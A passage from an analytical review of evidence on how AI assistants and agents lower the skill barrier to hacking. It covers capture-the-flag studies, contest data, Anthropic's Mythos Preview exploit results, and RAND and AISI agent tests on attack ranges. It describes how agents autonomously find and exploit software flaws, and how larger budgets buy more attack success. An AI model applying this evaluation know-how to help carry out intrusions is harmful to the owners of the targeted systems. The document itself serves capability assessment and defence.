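Che and colleagues also calculated the effect separately for each task and then combined the eight results. By this method, a random attempt with the code would get further than a random attempt without it 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant, which they attribute to having only eight tasks. Both analyses point in the same direction, but the second leaves it uncertain whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

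These results are compatible with RAND's. If an attack has eight steps and a novice normally gets stuck at the third, getting one step further is a measurable improvement, but the attack is still unfinished. The tasks in *Script Kiddie Uplift* were also deliberately easy, while almost no one completed RAND's harder chains. And participants who receive code don't need to know how to get good code out of a chatbot, a skill that mattered a great deal elsewhere.

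Refusals were rare in Che and colleagues' tests of ten models, even when the same models identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation, yet half of RAND's AI users met at least one. Both findings can be true, because a low refusal rate can still affect many people over a long session. If a model refused 2% of requests at random and each person made 35 requests, about half of the people would have at least one refused (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%).

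A beginner may get further with more time to learn the tool. The student in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* had almost a year. She was one of the study's two authors, a computer science undergraduate with about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems. She used an agent framework called CAI, mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After practising on beginner puzzles from one competition, she attempted five from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers compared her results with reports from 29 people who had tried the same contest, though few had attempted every puzzle.

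| Puzzle | Student's time | Entrants' mean time | Entrants who solved it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiting a program, beginner | 7 hours | 1.8 hours | 89% of 18 |
| Website, easy | 1 hour | 0.8 hours | 100% of 7 |
| Miscellaneous, easy | 1 hour | 2.3 hours | 100% of 10 |
| Cryptography, medium | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours | 25% of 4 |
| Taking a program apart, hard | 4 hours | 7.7 hours | 50% of 4 |

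Solving four of the five puzzles is a good result for someone who had never entered such a contest. Her worst time came on the beginner-level puzzle, where the framework could not use a standard debugging tool correctly and she had to do a calculation by hand. Her years of engineering probably helped her there, and a beginner without them might have given up.

She also tried far more approaches than most entrants. On the beginner-level puzzle she needed 19, against an average of about four. On the cryptography puzzle she tried 20 without success, while the one expert who solved it needed a single attempt. The agent let her try each approach in relatively little time, but she still had trouble choosing the right one. Failed approaches only waste time in a puzzle, but on a defended network that many could set off a lot of alarms.

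The student said that before the study she had not known "how and where to start", and the researchers concluded that her main barrier had been a lack of orientation rather than technical ability. This resembles RAND's onboarding effect, which came from a very different kind of study. However, the evidence here is one person's account of her own learning. More than half of the 29 in the comparison group said they also used AI to automate or assist with their work. The company behind CAI gave the researchers early access and support, but no money.

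### What beginners did with the assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* looks more closely at why the same assistant helps some beginners and not others. It studied a 24-hour university competition with 17 new puzzles. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, including 17 who had never entered a CTF before. The researchers gave all the study participants a chat assistant that ran on three Claude models, and analysed 2,299 messages. No group worked without AI, so the study can't measure uplift, but it shows what people asked for and what they did with the answers.

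Among participants with little security knowledge, those experienced with AI did much better. Of the experienced AI users, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores and 91% solved more than one puzzle, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one puzzle or none. So did two of the three participants who had some security knowledge but little AI experience.

The researchers interpret this as a sign that skill with AI can partly make up for missing security knowledge. However, they measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and a high rating required more than five, so people with that rating already had some practice with security challenges. The groups were also small, and participants rated their own expertise. The result is better evidence that practice at solving security challenges with AI helps than that someone who is good with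 chatbots in general can hack without security experience.

Before the contest, most participants expected to work by trial and error, but the chat records show that the most common approach was to give the assistant the whole puzzle and ask for a solution. People with more AI experience described the problem in more detail and worked through it in stages. They succeeded in 62% of the tasks they took to the assistant, compared with 27% for the less experienced. The less experienced also encountered more errors, and 91% of refusals and similar safety blocks occurred in novices' conversations.

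Some of the weakest teams repeatedly gave the assistant the same puzzle, hoping that the next answer would be right. This worked only 13% of the time. On hard puzzles, people with little security knowledge tended to leave out important context at the start and then spend a long time refining an approach that could never work. They didn't recognise these dead ends, whereas Forescout's testers had steered models away from them.

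The stronger participants did not check the assistant's suggestions much either. Most had said in advance that they would want to understand a command before running it. During the contest, a typical participant sent back a command's output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested the command, and people rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions. The puzzle writer, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought that many users had come to do little more than pass commands and output between the assistant and the computer.

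One exception was a participant with no security experience who kept asking the assistant to explain things and used what they learned in the next request. They solved several puzzles and finished second among the complete beginners. They said their greatest limitation had been not knowing what to ask. The chatbot lowered the barrier for this person, but only because they were persistent and willing to learn, which an impatient criminal may not be.

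If users were adding so little, an agent might do as well without them. The researchers ran four agent systems on the same puzzles with the same three models, making 12 combinations. The best scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Agents had up to three attempts at each puzzle, and the top score isn't typical of the 12 combinations, since the worst scored only 300. But the best combination used a model that every participant also had, so the models may have been capable of more than RAND's participants could get out of them by chatting.

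### Faster experts and slower beginners

The largest comparison came from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training. In November 2025, its three-day NeuroGrid contest offered the same 36 puzzles to teams of people and to teams that directed AI agents. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares the 1,078 teams that attempted at least one puzzle, 120 with AI and 958 without.

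Teams with AI did better overall, but the pattern across skill levels depends on whether one looks at how many puzzles they solved or how fast they solved them:

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

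Elite teams gained the most speed from AI. Weaker AI teams took 12.5% longer than comparable human teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Yet AI sometimes let weaker teams solve puzzles they would otherwise have missed, and the AI teams' advantage in puzzles solved was largest when Hack The Box included weaker teams in the comparison. The title's "hinders" is too strong for the whole result, because a beginner who takes longer but succeeds has gained something.

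The figure of 3.2 also overstates the difference, because Hack The Box calculated the ratio of solve rates for each puzzle and then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to puzzles that few people solved. Suppose AI teams solve one puzzle 60% of the time and human teams 50%, a ratio of 1.2, while on a second puzzle the rates are 10% and 1%, a ratio of 10. The average ratio is 5.6, although AI teams solved only about 1.4 times as many puzzles in total. In Hack The Box's simpler comparison, of teams that had solved at least one puzzle, the solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

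The decline towards the top of the table is partly due to the limited number of puzzles. A human team that already solves 20 of the 36 cannot improve by more than a factor of 1.8, however good its AI. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

There are two larger problems with using these figures to compare beginners and experts. First, teams chose whether to use an AI agent rather than being assigned one at random. Those that did had to be able to set one up, and they may have been more capable or more determined than the average human team. Many human teams solved nothing. Second, Hack The Box grouped teams by where they finished rather than by what they knew beforehand. A team that used its AI badly would finish low and be counted as weak, which makes it look as though AI doesn't help weak teams. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the elite comparison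 also includes only six AI teams.

Hack The Box advises employers to train staff in both security and AI, and it sells that training. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the company has drawn different lessons from them. In its March press release, Hack The Box (2026) wrote that AI "levels the playing field", while its later brief, *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, concluded that AI "amplified prepared teams". The company also reports in the brief that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest had registered an AI agent, but acknowledges that this does not prove the agents made them better.

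### Levelling or amplifying

The evidence from this period can be read in two ways. AI may mainly level skill, helping novices most because the model supplies what they lack. The number of capable attackers should then grow quickly. Or AI may mainly amplify skill, helping experts most because they can direct the model, spot its mistakes and give it the right context. In that case, existing experts should become more dangerous while most beginners stay at about the same skill level.

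The same numbers can show AI both levelling and amplifying differences in skill. Suppose AI raises a novice's score from 10 to 20 and an expert's from 60 to 80. The novice's score has doubled, while the expert's has risen by only a third. But the expert gained twice as many points, and the gap between them grew from 50 to 60. This is levelling if measured by ratios and amplifying if measured by differences. Hack The Box's falling solve-rate ratio is ambiguous in the same way.

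RAND's trial is the best designed for deciding between them, since it compared people with and without AI at different skill levels and controlled who got the AI. Its results lean towards levelling, on both completion and speed, but too weakly to be conclusive. Meta's trial had leaned the same way, also without statistical significance. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, participants below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly on one task partly through bad luck tend to do better on the next, with or without help.

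*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides much larger-scale evidence from picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's hacking contest for students. Between 20% and 26% of active first-time participants solved at least one hard puzzle in 2021, 2023 and 2024, compared with nearly half in 2026. The average newcomer in 2026 solved four times as many hard puzzles as in 2021. The top 50 teams in 2026 all solved every puzzle and finished with the same score, whereas 5,150 points had separated first and fiftieth place in 2021.

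This looks like levelling, and AI is the most plausible cause of such an abrupt change. But the contest did not record who used AI, and the puzzles changed from year to year. The identical scores at the top are weaker evidence than the newcomers' results, because the 50 teams that finished the contest might have differed greatly on harder puzzles. Kearns and colleagues also note that competitors who returned after 2023 were much less likely to improve their ranking than those who had returned earlier (41% against 84%). This doesn't establish that they had stopped learning, because it is harder to move up when everyone else is improving too.

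The argument that AI amplifies existing skill relies mainly on the contests. In the university CTF, people who knew both security and AI scored highest, but nobody tested whether they would have done so without AI. Hack The Box did have human-only teams for comparison, and its finding that elite teams sped up most is the best evidence for this reading, though there are doubts about who chose to use AI and how the company defined "elite". The chat records from the university contest are more persuasive about the mechanism, because they show experienced users supplying details that the assistant needed and beginners leaving them out.

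Much of the disagreement may come from treating knowledge of security and skill with AI as one thing, though a person can have either without the other. Outside security, *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned access to AI among 673 German IT apprentices. On tasks beyond their training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. Gains tended to be larger on the tasks apprentices did worst without AI, which is a levelling effect. But apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more, so AI also amplified the advantage of knowing how to use it. RAND's trial was less than a quarter of the size, and its participants also had to complete a whole chain of steps.

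Another randomised trial helps to show what levelling would mean. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some of 573 consultants ChatGPT, and training in using it, for data science tasks they had not learned to do. Those consultants scored higher than the ones without ChatGPT but lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, the trial found no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. In Schneier's terms, they had gained ability without skill. An attacker may not care about the difference as long as the model remains available, but a beginner who lacked the skill would be subject to the model's safeguards, price and mistakes.

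Lowering the skill barrier depends more on whether novices gain enough to break in than on whether they gain more than experts. An expert who becomes four times faster could already break into the target, while a novice who gets one step further still can't if the attack needs three more. With the chatbots of 2025, most of RAND's participants, including the technical ones, still could not complete the harder attack chains. Early help could still matter by keeping people from giving up, and Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and keep fixing known flaws.

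## April 2026: software flaws found and exploited without security training

The novices in the 2025 trials mostly had to apply a chatbot's advice to the target themselves. By early 2026, Anthropic was running its models as agents that searched large programs for unknown flaws with little human involvement. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser's code in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

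Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Ben Asher and colleagues asked it for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. They concluded that finding a flaw was roughly ten times cheaper than exploiting it, which favoured defenders, but warned that this was unlikely to last long. In 2024, Fang and colleagues had found that exploiting flaws was easier for GPT-4 than finding them, but their targets were easier than a modern browser, which has many defences against someone who has already found a flaw.

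On 7 April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially gave access to the model only to selected companies and open-source developers.

### The same flaws, two models

Anthropic turned the March experiment into a standard test. The model makes five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. To succeed, it has to copy a secret to another folder, which requires running code that the browser should never allow. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits. The system card's charts show success rates of 72.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.8%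 for Opus 4.6 over the same 250 attempts.

The flaws were in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical account of the model, the engine was tested without the browser's process sandbox, which separates a hijacked page from the rest of the computer, and without Firefox's other defences. Any one of these 181 exploits alone would therefore not have been enough to take over a Firefox user's computer. Opus 4.6 was tested under the same conditions, so the comparison between the two models is still fair.

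The total also overstates how varied the exploits were, because almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes the model started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to the system card's charts, although the model still got at least partial control in most attempts. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one.

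The 181 exploits are therefore better evidence of reliability than of range. Reliability matters a great deal to a beginner, who would need 125 attempts on average to get one working exploit at a success rate of 0.8%, but fewer than two at 72.4%. Mythos Preview also picked out the most promising flaws from a long list of crashes, a kind of choice that human testers needed years of experience to make. When Anthropic repeated the test in June, Mythos Preview succeeded 70.8% of the time, so the April result wasn't luck. Opus 4.8, a newer public model, succeeded 8.8% of the time.

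In another test, the models had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. Anthropic used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that finds bugs by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. The projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, where outside data enters the software. Anthropic ran each model once at each entry point and graded the worst crash it caused on five tiers, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

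| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 2 | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz: crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz: crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete control (tier 5) | 0 | 10 |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |

All ten programs that Mythos Preview took control of had the latest fixes installed. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a rate of 0.14%, so a single run against a program of the user's choice would almost certainly fail. An attacker who tries many programs and is willing to accept any of them has much better odds.

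Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is far larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws. It did about a quarter better on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, and about 90 times better on the Firefox exploits. Part of the reason is that Opus 4.6 already scored 67% on CyberGym, which left little room to improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar problem when Mythos Preview was compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the tests first used were close to the maximum, which hid the difference in exploit development. Epoch AI's own index, which includes harder tests, shows a big jump.

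One of those harder tests, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), kept more of the defences on. It gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with all of V8's own protections enabled. For each flaw, the models received a short description and the code that fixed it. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 to run its own code. Of eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did this, on one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's own agent software.

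Anthropic supplied access to Mythos Preview, but software graded the attempts, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the exploits. The gap is smaller when *ExploitBench* also gives credit for intermediate steps. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports those scores from tests by the American government's AI testing centre: 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8. Public models could get some of the way to an exploit, but that is of little use to someone without the skill to finish it.

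### What the model did itself

Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code in a sealed-off environment and gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, and one that handled data from the internet or checked passwords might get a 5. The researchers then had separate copies of the model search different files, starting with the highest-rated.

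Each copy of the model read its file and formed a hypothesis about what might go wrong. It ran the program to test the hypothesis, sometimes after adding code to show what was happening inside, and repeated this as needed. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration and the steps to reproduce it. Another copy read the report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which removed technically correct reports about problems that almost nobody would encounter.

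This covers much of what a vulnerability researcher does. People still chose the programs, paid for the runs and built the scaffold, which was much simpler than Singer and colleagues' Incalmo. Professional reviewers also checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

An existing tool made it much easier for the model to check its own work. Most of the flaws in the April report are errors in how a program handles memory, and the tool detects such errors almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 had sent to Mozilla were real. Like the flag in a CTF, the tool confirms a success without an expert. No equivalent exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password. Mythos Preview found many of those too, but the researchers could not confirm them as reliably.

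The clearest example of Mythos Preview replacing a skilled person is its work on a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of a machine that offered a certain file-sharing service. After the first request, the model spent several hours scanning hundreds of files, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit with no further help. An independent company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. A beginner can't provide that sort of guidance, which Forescout's testers had given to chatbots a year earlier. Carlini and colleagues describe the exploit as relatively straightforward because several of the usual defences didn't cover that code.

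Mythos Preview could also turn known flaws into exploits in bulk. The researchers gave it a list of 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that were disclosed in 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write exploits that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded. In a few cases the model referred to exploit walkthroughs that others had published, so some of this was recall, though a working copy of an old exploit is as useful to most attackers as an original one.

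In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported further Anthropic research in which the model exploited newly announced flaws in hours, a task that had previously taken weeks. Anyone slow to install updates therefore has much less time before an exploit exists.

### What it cost

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, cost roughly $10,000. One of the more complicated Linux exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

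If "several dozen" means about 40, each OpenBSD finding cost about $500. That is cheap compared with an expert's time and affordable for a criminal group, but it is a lot for a curious teenager, who would also have to keep paying through hundreds of runs that found nothing. Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent cost only $8.80 per exploit in 2024, but it received a description of each flaw and attacked much easier software.

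### Severity ratings and failures

Mythos Preview rated the severity of each flaw, which helps developers decide what to fix first. Professional reviewers working for Anthropic checked 198 of its reports. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% and were within one level in 98%. This is some of the first evidence on how well language models report the flaws they find.

Later checks were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that mostly outside reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Exact agreement on severity in this batch was therefore at most 62.4%, well below the 89% in April. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compares severity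 ratings in Anthropic's public list of flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers know best how people use their software, but may have reasons to play down its flaws.

Beginners who took the model's ratings at face value would often exaggerate their findings. This matters more for an honest tester than for an attacker, who can try the exploit to see whether it works.

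The model also failed at several of the attacks a skilled intruder would want most. It found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach from another machine, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them remotely, which Carlini and colleagues credit to the kernel's layered defences. All of its successful Linux exploits required the attacker to have some access to the machine already. The model found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems separate, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, according to an outside tester mentioned in the system card.

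Mythos Preview found and combined the flaws needed for its most alarming browser attacks by itself, but Anthropic's researchers then helped it make the attacks more serious. A novice would not have had that help. In one case, the result was a web page that could take over the operating system of anyone who visited it.

Mozilla's Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified, 180 of them rated high-severity. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's engineers, who had built a system to direct the search, remove duplicates and sort the results. The increase from the 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found therefore overstates the newer model's contribution. Mozilla rates flaws by their symptoms and seldom tries to exploit them, so a high-severity rating doesn't mean that an exploit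 exists. Its engineers also saw the model repeatedly attempt one kind of escape that an earlier redesign of the browser had made impossible.

### Could other models have found the same flaws?

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, argued that cheaper models could do much of the same work. In its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models tested, including a very small one, detected the FreeBSD flaw. But AISLE had given them only the relevant code. Finding that code in an operating system is much of the job, and a beginner wouldn't know which part to pick.

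David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models less information. For six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, they told each model which file to examine but nothing about the flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of its 18 attempts, including all three attempts at the FreeBSD flaw, but never found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. However, each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes, whereas Mythos Preview had a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The result shows that naming the right file does not make the problem easy, but not what GPT-5.5 would have found with similar resources.

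Bruce Schneier went further than AISLE, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He had a point about the details. Anthropic could describe almost none of the flaws the model had found, because in April maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. It published digital fingerprints of some of its reports, which will let it prove later that it had those documents in April, but readers can't use them to judge the reports' quality in the meantime.

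His objection is about finding flaws, where the measured advantage over other models is modest or uncertain. It doesn't address the exploit results, which matter more for the skill barrier because building the exploit was the step that had stopped most beginners. *ExploitBench* supports Anthropic's account of exploit building without relying on undisclosed flaws.

### The overnight exploits

Carlini and colleagues write that non-experts can use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities. As evidence, they report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and woke up to "a complete, working exploit".

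This is an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers tried, how many nights produced nothing, or which programs the model searched. There was no control group, so nobody knows what the same engineers would have achieved with Opus 4.6, or with a search engine and a few weeks of free time.

The engineers were also far from typical beginners, since they wrote software professionally at a leading AI company. They could presumably set up the program, read the model's code and check whether the exploit worked. Their colleagues included security specialists who had already built a scaffold for this task. A lack of formal training is by itself weak evidence of low skill, since L0pht's Space Rogue had no formal computer training either. On AISI's scale, these engineers would count as at least technical non-experts, and many would have known far more about software than the data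 analyst in AISI's example.

The engineers may also have had a generous budget. If each run has a 0.14% chance of taking complete control of a program, as the OSS-Fuzz results roughly suggest, and the runs are independent, a thousand runs have about a 75% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9986¹⁰⁰⁰) and would cost about $20,000 at the OpenBSD price. The engineers' searches may have been cheaper or better targeted, but one plain request and a small budget would probably not be enough for most people.

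Still, the anecdote fits the rest of the evidence. Security researchers made the request in the FreeBSD case, but an engineer from another field could have written the same request, and the model would have done the same work. It remains unknown how often this succeeds, or whether it works for someone who can't program at all. A fairer test would randomly assign engineers from outside the company to Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, give both groups the same programs and budget, and have security experts judge the results.

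In *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a podcast episode recorded two days later, Wiblin (2026) says the engineers' exploits targeted "critical security flaws", but Carlini and colleagues never call the flaws critical. Wiblin also quotes Nicholas Carlini, a leading security researcher at Anthropic, who said he had found more bugs with the model in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life combined. The model was therefore extremely useful to an expert too, and we can't tell from the April evidence whether experts or novices gained more.

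### Where the skills came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws. They attribute its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at fixing flaws.

The explanation is plausible because the work requires all three. A model has to understand code well enough to notice what its programmer overlooked, reason about how several small mistakes might combine, and work for hours without a person correcting it. The agents of 2024 and early 2025 lacked these abilities and failed because they wrote faulty commands and kept trying variations of one idea. Carlini and colleagues also consider exploit writing mostly mechanical. Mythos Preview relied on well-understood techniques, as most human attackers do.

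Outsiders can't check this account directly because Anthropic has not published a comparison with a similar model trained on less security material. A general model learns from a great deal of public writing about security, so "not explicitly trained" doesn't mean "never taught". The improvement on the Firefox test, from 0.8% for Opus 4.6 to 8.8% for Opus 4.8, is consistent with these skills growing along with general ability, but also with deliberate training.

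If Anthropic is right, developers can't keep such skills out of their models simply by not aiming for them, and any company's model will probably be good at hacking once it is good enough at programming. Anthropic's May post *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* predicted that the expertise needed to develop exploits would fall significantly as such models became more widely available.

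## Spring 2026: AI agents break into test networks on plain instructions

In spring 2026, RAND gave an AI agent the attack chains that most people in its earlier trial had failed to complete. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which a Claude model runs commands on a computer by itself, with the publicly available models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the original trial had eight hours and a 2025 chatbot, and almost none of them finished the harder chains.

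The prompts were plain requests with no meaningful security knowledge. A person monitored the runs but only had to step in when a process froze. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. They acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installing and running it daunting, though a chatbot can help with that.

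The conclusion about novices is an inference, because Sperisen and colleagues tested the agent themselves rather than watching novices use it, and compared its results with those of the earlier participants. A researcher knows roughly what a successful attack looks like and can tell a frozen process from a slow one. The inference still seems reasonable, because the prompts left so little room for expertise.

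 A trial with real beginners would settle the question, and at these prices the computing would be the cheapest part of it.

The retest used newer models than the original trial and also let the agent run its own commands, so it can't show how much each change contributed. The university contest suggests that letting the agent run commands mattered a good deal, since the best agent there would have placed second among the human teams with a model that every participant could also use in a chat window.

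One of RAND's models used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. That run would have cost more on a fresh machine, so the measurement is less reliable. Companies face a similar risk if they only partly clean up after a break-in, because the next agent may find much of the work already done.

Nobody was defending RAND's targets. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, and that tests of attack alone leave out any help AI gives defenders. They still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

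### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges give an agent an objective and leave it to find the path, whereas RAND's challenges led the solver through an attack question by question. In The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, the agent starts with a connection but no passwords or accounts. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI marks nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network.

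The range is easier than a real company in one way that the step count doesn't reflect. Its designers deliberately planted a route to the end, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear when it contrasts the range with a harder one built later, so an agent that keeps looking will always have something to find.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. It has only seven steps, but they are harder. The attacker has to get through ordinary IT systems before reaching the industrial ones.

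AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Each generation did better than the one before it on the same token budget. The newest models were the first to complete any steps of Cooling Tower reliably, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps.

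The steps vary a lot in difficulty, so the averages should be interpreted carefully. The best single run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only 43% of the attack measured by expert time. By these estimates, the expert would average about 16 minutes on each completed step and about 48 minutes on each of the remaining ten.

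The estimate of human time is uncertain. By April, AISI was estimating 20 hours for the same 32-step attack, up from 14, so the hours of expert work attributed to a model can rise without any change in the model. The number of completed steps is a more reliable measure for comparing models, though it is less informative about how much work they did.

### Buying more attempts at the problem

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results on the ranges by up to 59%. According to AISI's study, this required no particular technical sophistication from the operator. Users can therefore make up for some lack of skill by spending more money.

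An agent uses tokens whenever it reads the record of its earlier steps, chooses a command or checks the result. Long attacks need many commands, so they use many tokens even if nothing goes wrong. Something usually does go wrong, and a larger token budget lets the agent diagnose the error, go back and try another route. The operator only has to set a higher limit and wait.

Older models mostly made more of the same mistakes when given extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, explains that many of them soon stopped making progress because they lost track of the situation, could not recover from failures and planned badly over long tasks. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were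 solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI also gave the models a tool that fit more of their history into the limited amount of text they could consider at once. Specialists supplied the tool, so some of the benefit came from expert help. But AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the ability to use a large budget comes from the model.

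The gains from spending more do diminish. AISI found that performance on the ranges rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. If S is the average number of steps completed and T is the number of tokens,

S = a + b × log₁₀ T,

where a and b depend on the model. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million, so b is about 6.2 and each doubling of the budget adds about 1.9 steps. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need a budget nearly 400 times larger again to average all 32 steps. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with this model, according to AISI, so each of those enormous runs would cost more than $30,000. Waiting for a better model was a much cheaper way to get through the network.

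Shorter tasks cost little to attempt. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's hard tasks cost up to $20 an attempt, and a few cost nearly $100.

Irregular proposes judging affordability by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once extra tokens go to attempts that have already made a fatal mistake. An expert might recognise such an attempt and stop it early, while a beginner could set a limit, let the attempt fail and pay for another. This wastes money but takes very little knowledge.

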